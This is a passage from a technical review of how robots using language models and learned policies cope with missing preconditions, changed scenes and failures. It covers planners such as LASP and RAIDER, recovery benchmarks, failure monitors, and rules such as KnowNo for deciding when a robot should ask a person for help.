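4. *A wrong guess.* The system turns the first cause into a precondition, "the bread is in the middle of the board". The robot moves the bread and tries again, and the tomato rolls off again. Since the description has not changed, the system drops this precondition and goes on to the next cause. A different error would have counted as progress, and the system would have kept the precondition and started work on the new error.
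5. *A better guess.* The next precondition is "the tomato is sliced". The language model checks whether the planner already has a term for this. If not, the system adds one and looks up whether it is true of each object.
6. *The new plan.* Place now requires a sliced tomato, so the planner puts Slice before it. If it could find no plan, the language model would choose another object from the surroundings, such as a packet of sliced tomato.

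The new precondition stays in the planner, so the next whole tomato should cause no trouble. But the planner added it only after two falls, which would be a serious drawback with a hot pan. LASP also assumes that the listed effects of every action are complete. If the entry for Slice did not list a sliced tomato as an effect, the planner would not use Slice to produce one.

The researchers tested LASP in a simulated kitchen on nine cases across four tasks. They had removed one important precondition in seven of the cases and two important preconditions in the others. LASP and the systems they compared it with all used GPT-4.

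| Task | Steps in the best plan | Language model alone | Inner Monologue | ProgPrompt | LASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve fruit | 2 | 20% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Store fruit | 3 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heat a sandwich | 10 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Heat milk | 13 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 85% |

A language model with feedback did as well as LASP on short tasks. It did worse on long ones because it lost track of the robot's state, and at one point it generated an instruction to put down a cup the robot was not holding. A classical planner tracks the robot's state automatically. LASP's failures came in the milk task, when its language model wrongly classified "is a container" as something the planner's existing terms could express.

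These scores probably overstate how well LASP would do in a real kitchen. GPT-4 wrote the error descriptions, and its prompt included the condition that the robot had violated, so some descriptions may have hinted at the answer. The simulator also supplied the true properties of every object. A real robot relying on a camera would have neither advantage. Each baseline also had only five runs per task.

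The COWP and LASP scores are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger language models have replaced GPT-3 and GPT-4. In its own tests, COWP depended heavily on the language model. With a weak one, it handled only 6% of situations in the glass-washing task, and it kept serving water in dirty cups. A stronger model would probably guess causes better, but the robot could still fail because it lacked a knife or a good enough camera.

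### Checking the scene before acting

In *RAIDER* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, 2025), a language model writes a new list of preconditions for each action instead of relying on a fixed list. It first matches the words of the instruction to objects in the scene. It then generates questions about what might prevent the action and answers them with software tools, which can measure a distance, report what the robot is holding or look up an object's state. Finally, it classifies the action as possible, impossible or ambiguous and explains why. For example, if the instruction is to put a mug in a coffee machine, it checks whether something is already inside, which a general list of preconditions for "place" would usually omit.

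A second language model turns the explanation into a recovery plan, which may include questions to a person. In one example from its instructions, similar to the tomato case, the robot has to slice a lettuce but has no knife, so it asks where the knife is, fetches it, and comes back to slice the lettuce.

Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues tested RAIDER with GPT-4o on 260 cases from a simulated household. RAIDER explained the situation correctly in 88.8% of them, compared with 76.2% for a language model given a description of the entire scene. The results for absent, unsuitable and blocked objects are the most relevant here. The last column covers only cases that RAIDER explained correctly.

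| Problem | Fixed preconditions: correct explanation | Full scene description: correct explanation | RAIDER: correct explanation | RAIDER: valid recovery plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object absent | 13.6% | 63.6% | 90.9% | 94.7% |
| Object in the wrong state | 16.1% | 87.1% | 96.8% | 83.9% |
| Object of the wrong kind | 26.3% | 42.1% | 68.4% | 92.3% |
| Object blocked by another | 0% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 55.6% |

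RAIDER was much worse at handling objects of the wrong kind, such as a plastic tomato, than objects in the wrong state, such as a whole tomato. This was partly because the language model sometimes went ahead without checking that an object had the right properties. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough chance of getting from the problem to a valid plan: about 86% for an absent object, 81% for one in the wrong state, 63% for one of the wrong kind and 42% for a blocked one. The 260 cases cover eight categories, or roughly 30 cases each, so small differences between these figures mean little.

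Adding a description of the whole scene to RAIDER's explanation lowered the second model's rate of valid plans from 85.1% to 69.0%. With the description alone, the rate was 36.8%. The researchers suggest that irrelevant details caused the drop. Blocked objects were an exception, probably because clearing a path requires information about what else is nearby.

These scores reflect the researchers' judgement of whether each recovery plan was valid, and no robot carried the plans out. The answers to questions about objects' states and properties also came from the simulator's own records. In a separate demonstration, a real robot had to bring medicine to a patient. A chair was in the way, there were several medicines to choose from, the right one was out of reach, the robot did not recognise the patient, and the patient was looking away at the handover. The robot completed the delivery only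 because someone helped, for example by moving the chair, naming the medicine and bringing it closer. The robot diagnosed the problems but people did most of the work of fixing them, so the demonstration is stronger evidence for robot-led diagnosis than for robot-led recovery.

### Agents that write code and rehearse

By late 2026, the strongest systems no longer used a language model to fill gaps in a classical planner. *HexaShell* (2026) gives the model 14 basic tools for moving the arms, looking at the scene and reading the robot's state. The model writes a few lines of Python, runs them, reads the results and decides what to do next. The system uses no demonstrations. The model can test any movement in a dry run, which reports whether the arm can reach the position and what it might hit, without moving the robot. If the position is out of reach, the error message suggests one the arm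 can reach.

These tools made a large difference on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks. With the language model GPT-6-Astra and no guidance on individual tasks, HexaShell succeeded in 69.9% of episodes. The same model succeeded in 22.5% when it ran in an agent built by the RoboDojo team. On real two-armed robots, HexaShell succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts at nine tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting a papaya on a plate. GPT-6-Astra also judged these attempts, so that score depends partly on how well it reads images.

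About a page of written guidance per task raised the RoboDojo score to 85.0%. Much of this guidance supplies rules missing from the task instructions. For example, the instructions for a task based on mahjong do not make clear that the robot must move the tile drawn from the wall and leave the opponent's discard alone. The robot succeeded in none of 30 episodes without guidance and in all 30 with it.

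Plugging in a charger is closer to the tomato case. According to the guidance, a charger tilted by 3 degrees or more never went in, and if neither arm can hold it level at the socket, one arm should move the power strip for the other. In one test, dry runs showed that neither arm could hold the charger level, so the left arm moved the strip 37 cm and the right arm plugged in the charger. Like slicing the tomato, moving the strip is a missing step that makes the next action possible. The agent succeeded in 28 of 30 episodes with the guidance, compared with 9 without it.

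The agent got that step from the guidance, which another AI agent had drafted from records of earlier attempts and a person had reviewed, rather than working it out on the spot. On a new task, the robot starts without this help. The same developers had previously let an agent write special tools for every task, which produced about 78,000 lines of code. When they tested these tools on the episodes used to build them, the robot passed only 36%. It did much better with short written rules, which a person can also read and correct. However, the two versions also differ in how they see and move, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the written rules.

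The most common remaining failure is objects slipping from the fingers, which better rules would not fix. HexaShell succeeded in 46% of the guided RoboDojo episodes in which something slipped, and in 91% of the others. All these results come from the developers' own tests, which used fewer episodes than the official evaluations.

In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) let the agent practise first. It watches one demonstration and writes down what each object is for, the order of the steps and how to grip things. Then it rehearses the task in a simulator. After a failure, a reviewing agent receives the true cause from the simulator and edits the notes. The system keeps an edit only if it makes the failed attempt succeed. After practice, the notes stay fixed and the agent faces new scenes.

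On the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, this approach succeeded 83.4% of the time. The best trained policy reached 61.7%, although it had learned from 50 demonstrations per task. HexaShell reportedly reached 82.2% on the same benchmark without guidance and 96.8% with it, but under a different test procedure, so these results do not show which system is better.

After every movement, the agent of Fang and colleagues gets a "receipt" that gives the position it asked for, the position the arm reached, how far the fingers are open and whether they hold anything. The agent can then tell whether a command that ran also worked. A receipt would reveal the silent failure in which the robot's fingers close on nothing. But the robot would need its cameras to detect a whole tomato on the bread, because the arm would have gripped, moved and released it as instructed, and the receipt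 would show nothing wrong.

High scores on these benchmarks are only indirect evidence of how well a robot copes when an object is missing or unsuitable. Fang and colleagues argue that the notes carry over to a new setting if it has the same kinds of objects in the same roles, and if actions change them in the same way. If every rehearsal used sliced tomato, a whole tomato doesn't meet these conditions, and the notes may not mention a knife. RoboDojo groups its tasks under headings such as precision, memory and long sequences, so its scores don't show how often HexaShell would cope with a missing ingredient. RAIDER's tests are closer to the problem, although they used an older model and simpler actions.

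### Impossible steps and unwelcome ones

In the experiments, language models proposed many steps that the robot could not perform or that the user would reject. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, a language model working alone told the robot to "grab water". ProgPrompt filled a glass before turning on the tap. Inner Monologue suggested serving water from a bucket even though there was a clean glass in the room.

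In COWP and LASP, the language model supplies facts and the planner builds the plan using only actions the robot has, so an impossible step such as "grab water" can never get into it. The planner cannot check whether the facts are sensible, though. If the language model answers that a bucket can serve as a drinking vessel, the planner will produce a logical plan for serving water in a bucket. COWP's last question, which asks for the most suitable substitute, makes this less likely, but the answer comes from the same language model. The wording of the questions also affects the results, which got worse when Ding and colleagues replaced "suitable" with "possible".

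RAIDER compares the model's assumptions with the scene. Its software also issues a warning when the model calls tools that don't exist or draws a conclusion before the tools return results. It issued these warnings in 5.3% of cases, and the model corrected itself in 86.8% of those. The model has to come up with the checks itself, however, and missed checks caused 47.4% of RAIDER's wrong explanations. This is the qualification problem again, except that a language model now generates the list of things to check.

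Another way to catch a bad step is to work out its result in advance. Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026), in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, did this for an agent in simulated kitchens. Before each choice, the agent sees what each available action would lead to under the simulator's rules. It can also reuse steps from similar situations, such as a cutting sequence from an earlier sandwich when making a burger. Across three benchmarks, the full system improved first-attempt success over earlier methods by up to 37%.

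The preview has two limits that matter outside a simulator. It covers only the next step, so it may show a tomato resting on bread but not the sandwich falling over two steps later. It also works only when the rules of the world are known. Li and colleagues had to leave it out on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks where the agent, much like a robot in a real kitchen, cannot know the results of its actions in advance.

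Dry runs and rehearsals can work with less complete knowledge, but each covers only part of the problem. A dry run in HexaShell can show that the arm will reach the tomato, but not that the knife will cut it. Rehearsal lets a robot learn from dropping simulated tomatoes instead of real ones, which is much better as long as the simulated tomatoes behave like real ones in the ways the task depends on.

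There is much less evidence on steps that users would reject. A robot may be able to pick up a knife in a home where the parents of a small child would never allow it. None of the checks above would stop it, because they test only whether a step will work. Ding and colleagues counted plans as failures if people would find them unacceptable, such as a plan to serve drinking water in a pan. But their judges were six engineering students who read the plans, and someone in a care home might judge such a plan differently.

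Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues gave RAIDER a tool for looking up the user's preferences in a file of 13 short statements, including one that the user loves apples. They present two examples in which this helped the robot work out which object the user meant. But knowing that a user loves apples tells a robot little about whether they would accept cucumber in a tomato sandwich. COWP's robot explained its choice only when it put the bowl on the table, when the user could complain but it was too late to choose something else. This is one reason to ask a person before acting.

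## Benchmarks: learned policies in changed scenes

A vision-language-action model has no written rules. It learns to turn images and instructions into movements from examples, usually recordings of people doing the task by remote control. Its equivalent of a missing rule is a situation unlike those in the recordings. The model still outputs a movement in that situation, but nothing in its training makes the movement suitable.

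*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy's failure in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in which a simulated robot does housework. In all 199 training recordings of the bacon-cooking task, the bacon tray was at about the same height in the fridge. In seven of the ten test scenes, it was on a shelf about 41 cm lower. The team's score on the task fell from 0.757 out of 1 the previous year to 0. The policy also scored zero in the other three scenes, so the lower shelf is probably only part of the explanation.

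This differs from a blind spot, in which the robot cannot tell two situations apart. The cameras may show the lower shelf clearly, but the policy has no example of reaching for it. Larchenko and colleagues describe a similar gap in the order of steps. The people in the recordings do the steps of each task in a particular order, so a robot that skips one can end up in a state that no recording covers, such as standing at a closed fridge with both hands full.

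Many trained policies also predict a short sequence of movements at once, called an action chunk, and carry out several of them before using a new camera image. If someone moves the tomato in the meantime, the arm continues towards the tomato's old position.

### Changing the scene while the robot works

Most robustness tests change the scene before the robot starts. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, changed it partway through, in 8,000 pairs of simulated runs:

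1. The policy does the task undisturbed while the simulator records its actions.
2. The simulator returns to the same starting state and replays the same actions until the gripper comes close to the object it has to handle.
3. One thing changes, and the policy continues from there.

Both runs are identical until the change, so a difference in the outcome reflects the change and not an unlucky start. All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate after a change, completed 6,427 tasks undisturbed. With the change, it failed at 1,336 of those and succeeded at 264 others, so its success rate fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. A small drop can be misleading when a policy has a low success rate to begin with. SmolVLA lost only 11.0 points, but it completed just 26.1% of tasks undisturbed, and with the change it failed at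 more than half of those.

The size of the loss depended on what changed:

| Change | Loss across the fourteen policies, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Target or its destination moves | 21.2 to 52.4 |
| Camera shifts or its image becomes noisy | 13.3 to 49.7 |
| Lighting, textures or clutter change | 1.2 to 16.2 |
| An obstacle appears | 1.8 to 8.3 |

Only the moved objects and the obstacle change the task situation. The other changes affect what the robot perceives and are closer to sensor faults, and none of the changes is an execution slip. Changes in what the robot perceives can hurt performance as much as changes in the task situation. One policy, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when its images became noisy.

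Outdated movements explain only part of the loss. On 800 of the pairs, Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions each policy carried out before it received a new image. The number of actions affected performance, but the policies still succeeded less often with a change than without one at every setting they tried.

A comparison of two runs cannot separate the harm of a changed scene from the harm of a change that arrives at a bad moment. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, added a third run to do this. The robot receives five instructions in a row, and the change affects one of them. In the Base run nothing changes. In the Pre run the change is already in place when the affected instruction begins. In the Mid run it arrives while the robot is moving. The total effect then splits into two parts:

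Mid − Base = (Pre − Base) + (Mid − Pre)

The first bracket is the effect of the changed scene, and the second is the effect of timing. In an invented example, a policy succeeds in 80% of Base runs, 68% of Pre runs and 73% of Mid runs. The changed scene lowers success by 12 points, but success is 5 points higher when the policy meets the change partway through, so the total loss is 7 points.

In the main test, Pakdamansavoji ran ten policies on 1,526 cases each, with hypotheses fixed in advance. Every policy's success rate on the affected instruction fell, by 4.4 to 9.9 points. Changes to what the robot sees, such as a camera shift, lowered success by 5.4 points less when they came mid-motion than when they were there from the start, probably because the arm was already close to its target. When Pakdamansavoji reset the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but left the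 scene changed, every policy did worse than when it continued from mid-motion. The timing of physical changes had no detectable effect.

The harm also extended to the instruction after the affected one. Even when a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one with the change still in place. A robot can therefore seem to handle a change but fail the next task because of it.

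CALVIN-MAX includes two kinds of slip, a push on the robot's arm and a block that slips from the gripper, which together make up 450 of its 7,828 cases. Pakdamansavoji groups both with moved objects and obstacles as physical changes, so the result on timing does not separate slips from changed scenes. In another 298 cases, the instruction changes partway through to give the robot a new goal, but the main test left these out.

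### Starting from the robot's own mistakes

Two other benchmarks start from states that mostly resulted from robots' own actions. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran six trained policies on 130 simulated tasks and collected 2,178 states in which something had gone wrong but success was still possible. It sorted these states into four levels by what recovery requires. The last column gives the average success rate over six tested policies and four groups of tasks, with each policy and each group weighted equally.

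| Level | What recovery requires | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action retry | Repeat the action, since nothing important has changed | 33% |
| 2. Action adaptation | Adjust the action to an object that has shifted slightly | 22% |
| 3. Object state recovery | Restore the object first, for example by setting a displaced bowl right | 14% |
| 4. Environmental recovery | Clear away something the task never involved | 3% |

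Every case begins with a failure during execution. Levels 1 and 2 test execution slips, since the robot only has to repeat the action, perhaps a little differently. At levels 3 and 4, the failure creates a new situation in which the robot must take a step that the original task did not include. These levels are closer to the case of the whole tomato, which also needs a preparatory step before the usual action can work. On the most varied group of tasks, all six policies scored zero at level 4.

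The averages are more reliable than the individual scores. Two policies, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, have identical published figures in seven of sixteen columns, which may be a copying error. A language model that can process video assigned each case to a level, so some cases may be at the wrong level.

*RoboRecover* has 2,000 cases on two simulated platforms. It records the actions that led to a bad state and replays them, so that every policy starts from the same point. Success in undisturbed runs predicted recovery poorly. On the LIBERO platform, a policy called UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of undisturbed runs but only 48.00% of recovery cases. Another policy, π0.5, succeeded in fewer undisturbed runs (94.17%) but more recovery cases (64.40%).

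On the other platform, policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the states taken from their own failures, while other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of the same states. Part of this gap comes from selection, because each state was included after its own policy had failed there. The gap still suggests that a second policy could help where the first is stuck.

*RoboRecover* also classifies what went wrong. In a "wrong pose", the robot is badly positioned relative to an object, and in a "stage rollback", it has lost its grip or earlier progress. Both are mostly slips. In a "scene change", earlier contact has altered the scene so the robot cannot continue as before. "Wrong target" fits neither group well, because the robot may have carried out the wrong action perfectly.

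The four benchmarks therefore cover missing rules to very different degrees:

| Benchmark | Changed task situation | Execution slip | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-MAX | Moved target or destination, obstacle | None | Camera, image noise, lighting, textures, clutter |
| CALVIN-MAX | The same, plus a revised goal | Pushed arm, lost grip | The same |
| LIBERO-Recover | Levels 3 and 4, after a failure | Levels 1 and 2 | None |
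| RoboRecover | Scene change, after contact | Wrong pose, stage rollback | Wrong target |

### Surprises that the designers chose

All of these tests took place in simulation, and their designers decided what could go wrong, which has a large effect on the scores. Zhang and colleagues used two fixed versions of each change, such as two different camera shifts. Depending on the policy, the largest gap in success rate between two versions of the same kind of change was 12.2 to 36.4 percentage points. Testing only the easier versions would have made the robots look much more robust.

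Liu and colleagues collected failures from policies running undisturbed rather than choosing them individually. But they used standard tasks and starting scenes, so the collection covers robots' mistakes in familiar kitchens but not their behavior in unfamiliar ones. The other benchmarks use a deliberately chosen mix of cases. *RoboRecover*, for instance, kept only cases in which four reference policies succeeded between 2 and 18 times in 20 attempts. Its scores are useful for comparing policies but of little use for estimating how often a robot would recover in a home.

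The tests also leave out cases where the robot cannot finish the task. Zhang and colleagues checked that their changed scenes were valid, and Pakdamansavoji manually reviewed 400 altered cases and judged none impossible and two unclear. This makes the scores easier to interpret, because failures can be attributed to the policy, but it also means that stopping is never the right response. A robot that stops and reports the problem gets the same success score as one that continues and falsely reports that it has finished, though a user would much prefer the first.

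No change in LIBERO-MAX or CALVIN-MAX removes a needed object or replaces it with one in the wrong state, so a robot could do well on both without having to work out that something needs slicing.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A separate monitor can step in when something looks wrong, without changing the trained policy. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares each camera image with images from normal runs. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures the distance from the current image's list to the nearest stored list from a normal run. A distance above a threshold counts as an anomaly. The researchers chose the threshold using a small set of images they had labelled as normal or abnormal.

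The robot then tries up to three responses in order:

1. *Pause.* It waits a few seconds, in case the problem goes away.
2. *Perturb.* It moves the arm slightly at random and tries again from there.
3. *Reset.* It moves to a new starting position, chosen from those that have tended to lead to success, and starts the action again.

On two real robot arms, one reaching for a door handle and one placing an object in a bowl, this raised the success rate when people interfered or the arm strayed from its path. The main drawback was that the robot sometimes started a recovery when it could have continued.

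Pausing works well when someone's hand blocks the camera. With a whole tomato, the monitor might well detect that the tray looks unusual, but none of the three responses would help, because the tomato would still be whole after a pause, a small arm movement or a fresh start. The method recovers the action the robot is already carrying out, and Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that some failures require a different action.

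*RESETTLE* monitors the policy's proposed movements instead of the camera images. Many policies generate movements from random noise, so they can propose different movements for the same scene. At each decision, RESETTLE generates two proposals and measures how far apart they are. The threshold is the 95th percentile of this disagreement on the training data, so about one in twenty training decisions exceeds it. To avoid reacting to chance, RESETTLE intervenes only after two decisions in a row exceed the threshold.

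It then finds the most similar camera image in the successful demonstrations of the same task, moves the robot one step towards the position it had in that image, and returns control to the policy. A second network can adjust this step to fit the current scene. On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes conditions before the robot starts, this helped three policies, but by very different amounts for different problems:

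| Policy | Robot starts in an unusual position | Objects are laid out differently | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 44.4% to 61.1% | 61.1% to 66.4% | 49.3% to 58.0% |
| π0.5 | 63.6% to 81.4% | 78.8% to 80.3% | 70.0% to 73.7% |
| QwenPI | 61.0% to 82.4% | 79.1% to 80.1% | 80.2% to 84.6% |

Most of the benefit came when the robot itself was out of place. This fits the method, which steers the arm back towards a position from an earlier success. When the objects have changed instead, an old arm position is a less useful guide.

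A more basic limit is that the monitor misses errors the policy makes consistently. This is why it never triggered in the failures described earlier, with the butter outside the basket and the bowl caught against a drawer. It would also miss the error if both proposals were to move a whole tomato to the bread. Lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms without reliably catching such errors, because the two proposals may be almost identical. To catch them, a monitor must check something other than the policy's consistency.

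One option is to check progress towards the goal. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation (Agia, 2026), combines a test of whether a policy's movements stay consistent over time with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. The two checks detect different failures. A policy that leaves the butter outside the basket would pass the consistency test, but a model that compares the scene with the instruction might detect the mistake.

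### Separate skills for recovery

*Recova* checks the scene in this way and also gives the robot recovery actions to take when a check fails. One trained policy does the task and another does the recovery. The recovery policy receives its own short instruction, such as "push the stuck ring down", instead of the instruction for the whole task, so the robot can use the same recovery in any task where a ring gets stuck.

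A vision-language model runs the process. It first uses the instruction and the opening images to determine what the finished task should look like. While the robot works, the model compares recent images with the starting scene and decides whether to intervene. If the scene has been disturbed and a trained recovery fits, the recovery policy tries it within a time limit. Before the task restarts, the model checks whether the robot can work with the scene again. Otherwise, an operator's demonstration becomes new training data.

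Some recoveries restore the scene, such as setting a fallen object upright, and others change the approach, such as opening an oven from another direction. The recoveries most relevant to missing rules prepare the next step, such as bringing an object within reach. Slicing a tomato would also belong in this group, but the robot could do it only after a person had demonstrated slicing or the system had worked out how in a simulated copy of the workspace.

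On four real tasks, average success rose from 23.8% to 77.5% after the policies trained on data from the robots, including the operators' demonstrations. Adding recovery skills raised it to 87.5%, so training accounted for most of the improvement. On one task, the share of attempts that needed human help fell from 87.5% to 0% over four rounds, but this result covers only failures that recurred at the same workstation. In simulation, Recova beat the best earlier systems by 7.1 points on one benchmark and 26.9 on another, although the scores for those systems came from previous publications.

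Larchenko and colleagues tried something similar and found no benefit they could attribute to it. A language model watched the cameras, and when their policy stopped making progress, GPT-6 Astra took control for a short recovery. On one task, two monitored runs averaged 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone, but Astra never acted in one of those runs. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, the system scored zero in all eight scenes because control returned after each recovery to a policy that could not do the precise step. Recova avoids part of this problem by also training the task policy.

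### Recovery that nobody taught

Larchenko and colleagues submitted a different system, which finished ninth in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge. In it, one trained policy handled most of the 100 tasks and GPT-6 Astra handled 14. The score for each attempt is the share of goal conditions that the robot meets. The policy alone averaged 0.392. The submitted system averaged 0.446 and met every goal condition in 27.3% of attempts. These figures are the team's own, because the organisers re-evaluated only the top-ranked entries.

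The policy often tried to recover from mistakes, although its training recordings contained no examples of recovery. After dropping a beetroot, the robot picked it up and went on with the task. In another run, it put a rubbish bin down too early, then placed a can straight into it, skipping the usual step of picking the bin up again. The second case is more interesting than the first, which was a simple execution slip, because the usual order of steps no longer applied and the robot found another.

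The team's earlier single-task policies had made no attempts to recover, and a multi-task policy had made only hesitant ones. Larchenko and colleagues suggest that training on 100 tasks gave the new policy a wider range of actions to draw on. This is plausible, but they describe the recovery attempts without counting how many worked. In the ten tasks whose failures they classified in both years, they attributed around 30 failures each year to poor handling of objects. They point out that the newer policy reached more of the difficult steps, where such failures occur.

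Attempts to teach recovery directly had modest results. Scripted recoveries raised the success rate at turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. With human corrections, the score on a coffee task rose from 0.267 to 0.367, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Continuing the main training alone closed most of the gap.

GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.639 on its 14 tasks, compared with 0.108 for the policy. The comparison favours Astra because the team chose tasks on which Astra had done better in trials or the policy scored about zero. Astra had also practised each task in training scenes, with tools that let it save the scene, try one part repeatedly and check which goal conditions it had met. During the last two days of this practice, it succeeded in 8 of 17 first attempts in a training scene with an unfamiliar layout.

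Astra's failures were mainly in control. It had trouble with pouring and other fast movements, sometimes placed things inaccurately, and occasionally knocked objects out of place. It received no information about force or contact, so it had to judge from images and finger positions whether it was holding something. Better rules would do little about most of these problems. In a different kind of failure, Astra could get stuck in a loop when a task looked finished because it did not notice what was still missing. Larchenko and colleagues think more practice would help with most of the failures, but it would be expensive, since even a single attempt in the evaluation took a median of 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars.

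### An object of another kind

Picking up a dropped beetroot uses a movement that the policy already has, but the policy's limits are clearer when the robot needs a new one. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 one demonstration of each new task, then trained it with online reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and receives a signal when it succeeds. On ten simulated tasks, the average success rate was zero before the demonstration, 33.5% after it and 91.2% after practice.

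The researchers then changed the objects without giving the policy more practice. When they replaced an object with a differently shaped one of the same kind, the result depended on whether the old grasp still worked. Success at putting a bowl in a drawer fell only from 98.7% to 90.7%, but success at putting a mug in a microwave fell from 89.3% to 20.7%. Swapping the starting positions of two objects reduced success to zero in all five tasks where they tried it. The policy also failed with an object of a different category, both before and after practice, because the object had to be handled differently.

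The policy had no chance to practise with the new object, so this test does not rule out that a robot could learn to handle it. In a separate test of practice alone, Kowshik and colleagues left out the initial demonstration, and the robot never succeeded, however long it practised. It received a useful signal only when it completed a task, and without an example to start from, it never did. Gradually widening the range of starting positions helped with larger shifts, but the researchers found that this could not produce behaviour beyond what the starting policy could already do.

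These results are compatible with the recoveries that Larchenko and colleagues saw. A policy trained on many tasks can combine familiar actions in a new order, which may be enough when something has fallen, a step has come too early, or a tomato is still whole and the policy has learned to slice. If the policy has never used a knife, hours of practice may produce nothing, but one demonstration by a person could give it a starting point.

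## Experiments on when a robot should ask for help

Even a short question takes up someone's time, as a demonstration does, so a robot that asks about everything saves its owner little work. But a robot that never asks will eventually make a mistake, such as putting a whole tomato on the bread. Researchers have tried several rules for deciding when an answer is worth the interruption.

### The price of a question

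Suppose a robot is about to act, and the action is wrong with probability *p*. Let *W* be the cost of acting wrongly and *Q* the cost of interrupting someone. If the person always gives a correct answer, the robot should ask when

*p* × *W* > *Q*

The sandwich robot with the blind spot finds a whole tomato on one morning in five, so its *p* is 20%. An ordinary question again costs 1, and the other costs below are invented.

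| Situation | *p* | *W* | *p* × *W* | *Q* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snack for the owner | 20% | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | Act |
| Lunch for a guest | 20% | 10 | 2 | 1 | Ask |
| The same lunch, but the only person at home is asleep | 20% | 10 | 2 | 15 | Act |
| Lunch for a guest who is very unlikely to be allergic to tomato | 1% | 500 | 5 | 1 | Ask |

In the allergy case, the robot should ask even though it is 99% sure. With stakes that high, asking is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.2% (1 ÷ 500). In the sleeper case, acting is better than waking someone up, but leaving the tomato out might be better than either, and the formula doesn't include that option.

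An answer may also fail to prevent the mistake. If *h* is the probability that it succeeds, the robot should ask only when *h* × *p* × *W* > *Q*. With a helper whose answers succeed 40% of the time, the benefit of asking about the guest's lunch falls from 2 to 0.8, which is less than *Q*.

The robot can sometimes reuse an answer, though. It would have to ask "Is the tomato sliced today?" every morning, but it could ask just once where the owner keeps the sliced tomatoes. For the snack, an answer that stays true for two mornings saves 1.6, which makes the question worth asking even though it was not worth asking for one sandwich.

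The hard part is estimating *p*, because the robot has to derive it from its own confidence, and a trained model can be very confident even when it is wrong.

### KnowNo and its guarantee

KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues presented in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), avoids setting costs. The designer instead chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 10%. According to Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, it was the first popular method to combine a robot's language model with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that replaces a single best guess with a set of options. For the sandwich robot it would work like this:

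1. The designer collects past cases in which the right next action is known. For each one, the language model lists several options and gives each a probability.
2. Each case gets a score: 1 minus the probability of the right option. A high score means that the model nearly ruled out the right action.
3. The designer sorts the scores from low to high. With 19 cases and a failure rate of 10%, the cut-off is the score in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.
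4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option whose own score is no higher than the cut-off. These options form the prediction set.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the 18th score is 0.75. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives 62% to taking a slice from the tray, 30% to taking one from a packet and 8% to using cucumber, the first two options remain, so the robot asks for help. If the model gives 93% to the tray, only that option remains, and the robot takes the slice without asking.

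The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same mix as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the first 18, so the right option is in the prediction set at least 90% of the time. The robot carries out the right option if it is the only one in the set. If the set also contains other options, the robot asks a person to choose, and the guarantee assumes that the person chooses correctly.

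The guaranteed rate is an average over all cases, so the robot could be right every time on easy tasks and half the time on hard ones. The guarantee also covers only whether the right option is in the set, so a robot that kept every option and asked for help every time would satisfy it.

### A kitchen unlike the calibration kitchens

The argument about ranks fails if the new case does not resemble the old ones. Suppose the designer collected all 19 cases in kitchens with sliced tomatoes, and the robot moves to the home where one tomato in five is whole. The robot's object list still records whole and sliced tomatoes alike as "tomato", so the model gives 95% to placing the tomato on the bread and 3% to slicing it first. Only the first option passes the cut-off, and the robot puts a whole tomato on the bread without asking. If it still chooses correctly on 90% of the other mornings, its overall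 success rate is 72% (0.8 × 0.9) instead of the promised 90%.

The robot's own figures would not show the drop. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) makes the general point that the conformal guarantee does not hold when the domain changes. The designer could collect new cases in the new home, but someone would have to label them, and they would still leave out situations nobody has encountered yet.

AmbiK shows that a method can also do badly when the calibration cases do resemble the new ones. It is a set of 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, all in text. Each pair has one ambiguous and one unambiguous version of a task, with a list of the objects in the room. In one pair, the robot has to make coffee and pour it "into a ceramic mug" or just "into a mug", and the room contains a ceramic mug and a glass one. Language models drafted the instructions, and three people on the team checked them. Ivanova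 and colleagues sorted the ambiguous versions by what the robot needs to know:

| Type | Share of pairs | Example | Should the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 42% | Which mug? | Always |
| Common sense | 42.5% | What to toast bread with? | Rarely |
| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate can go in the microwave? | Rarely |

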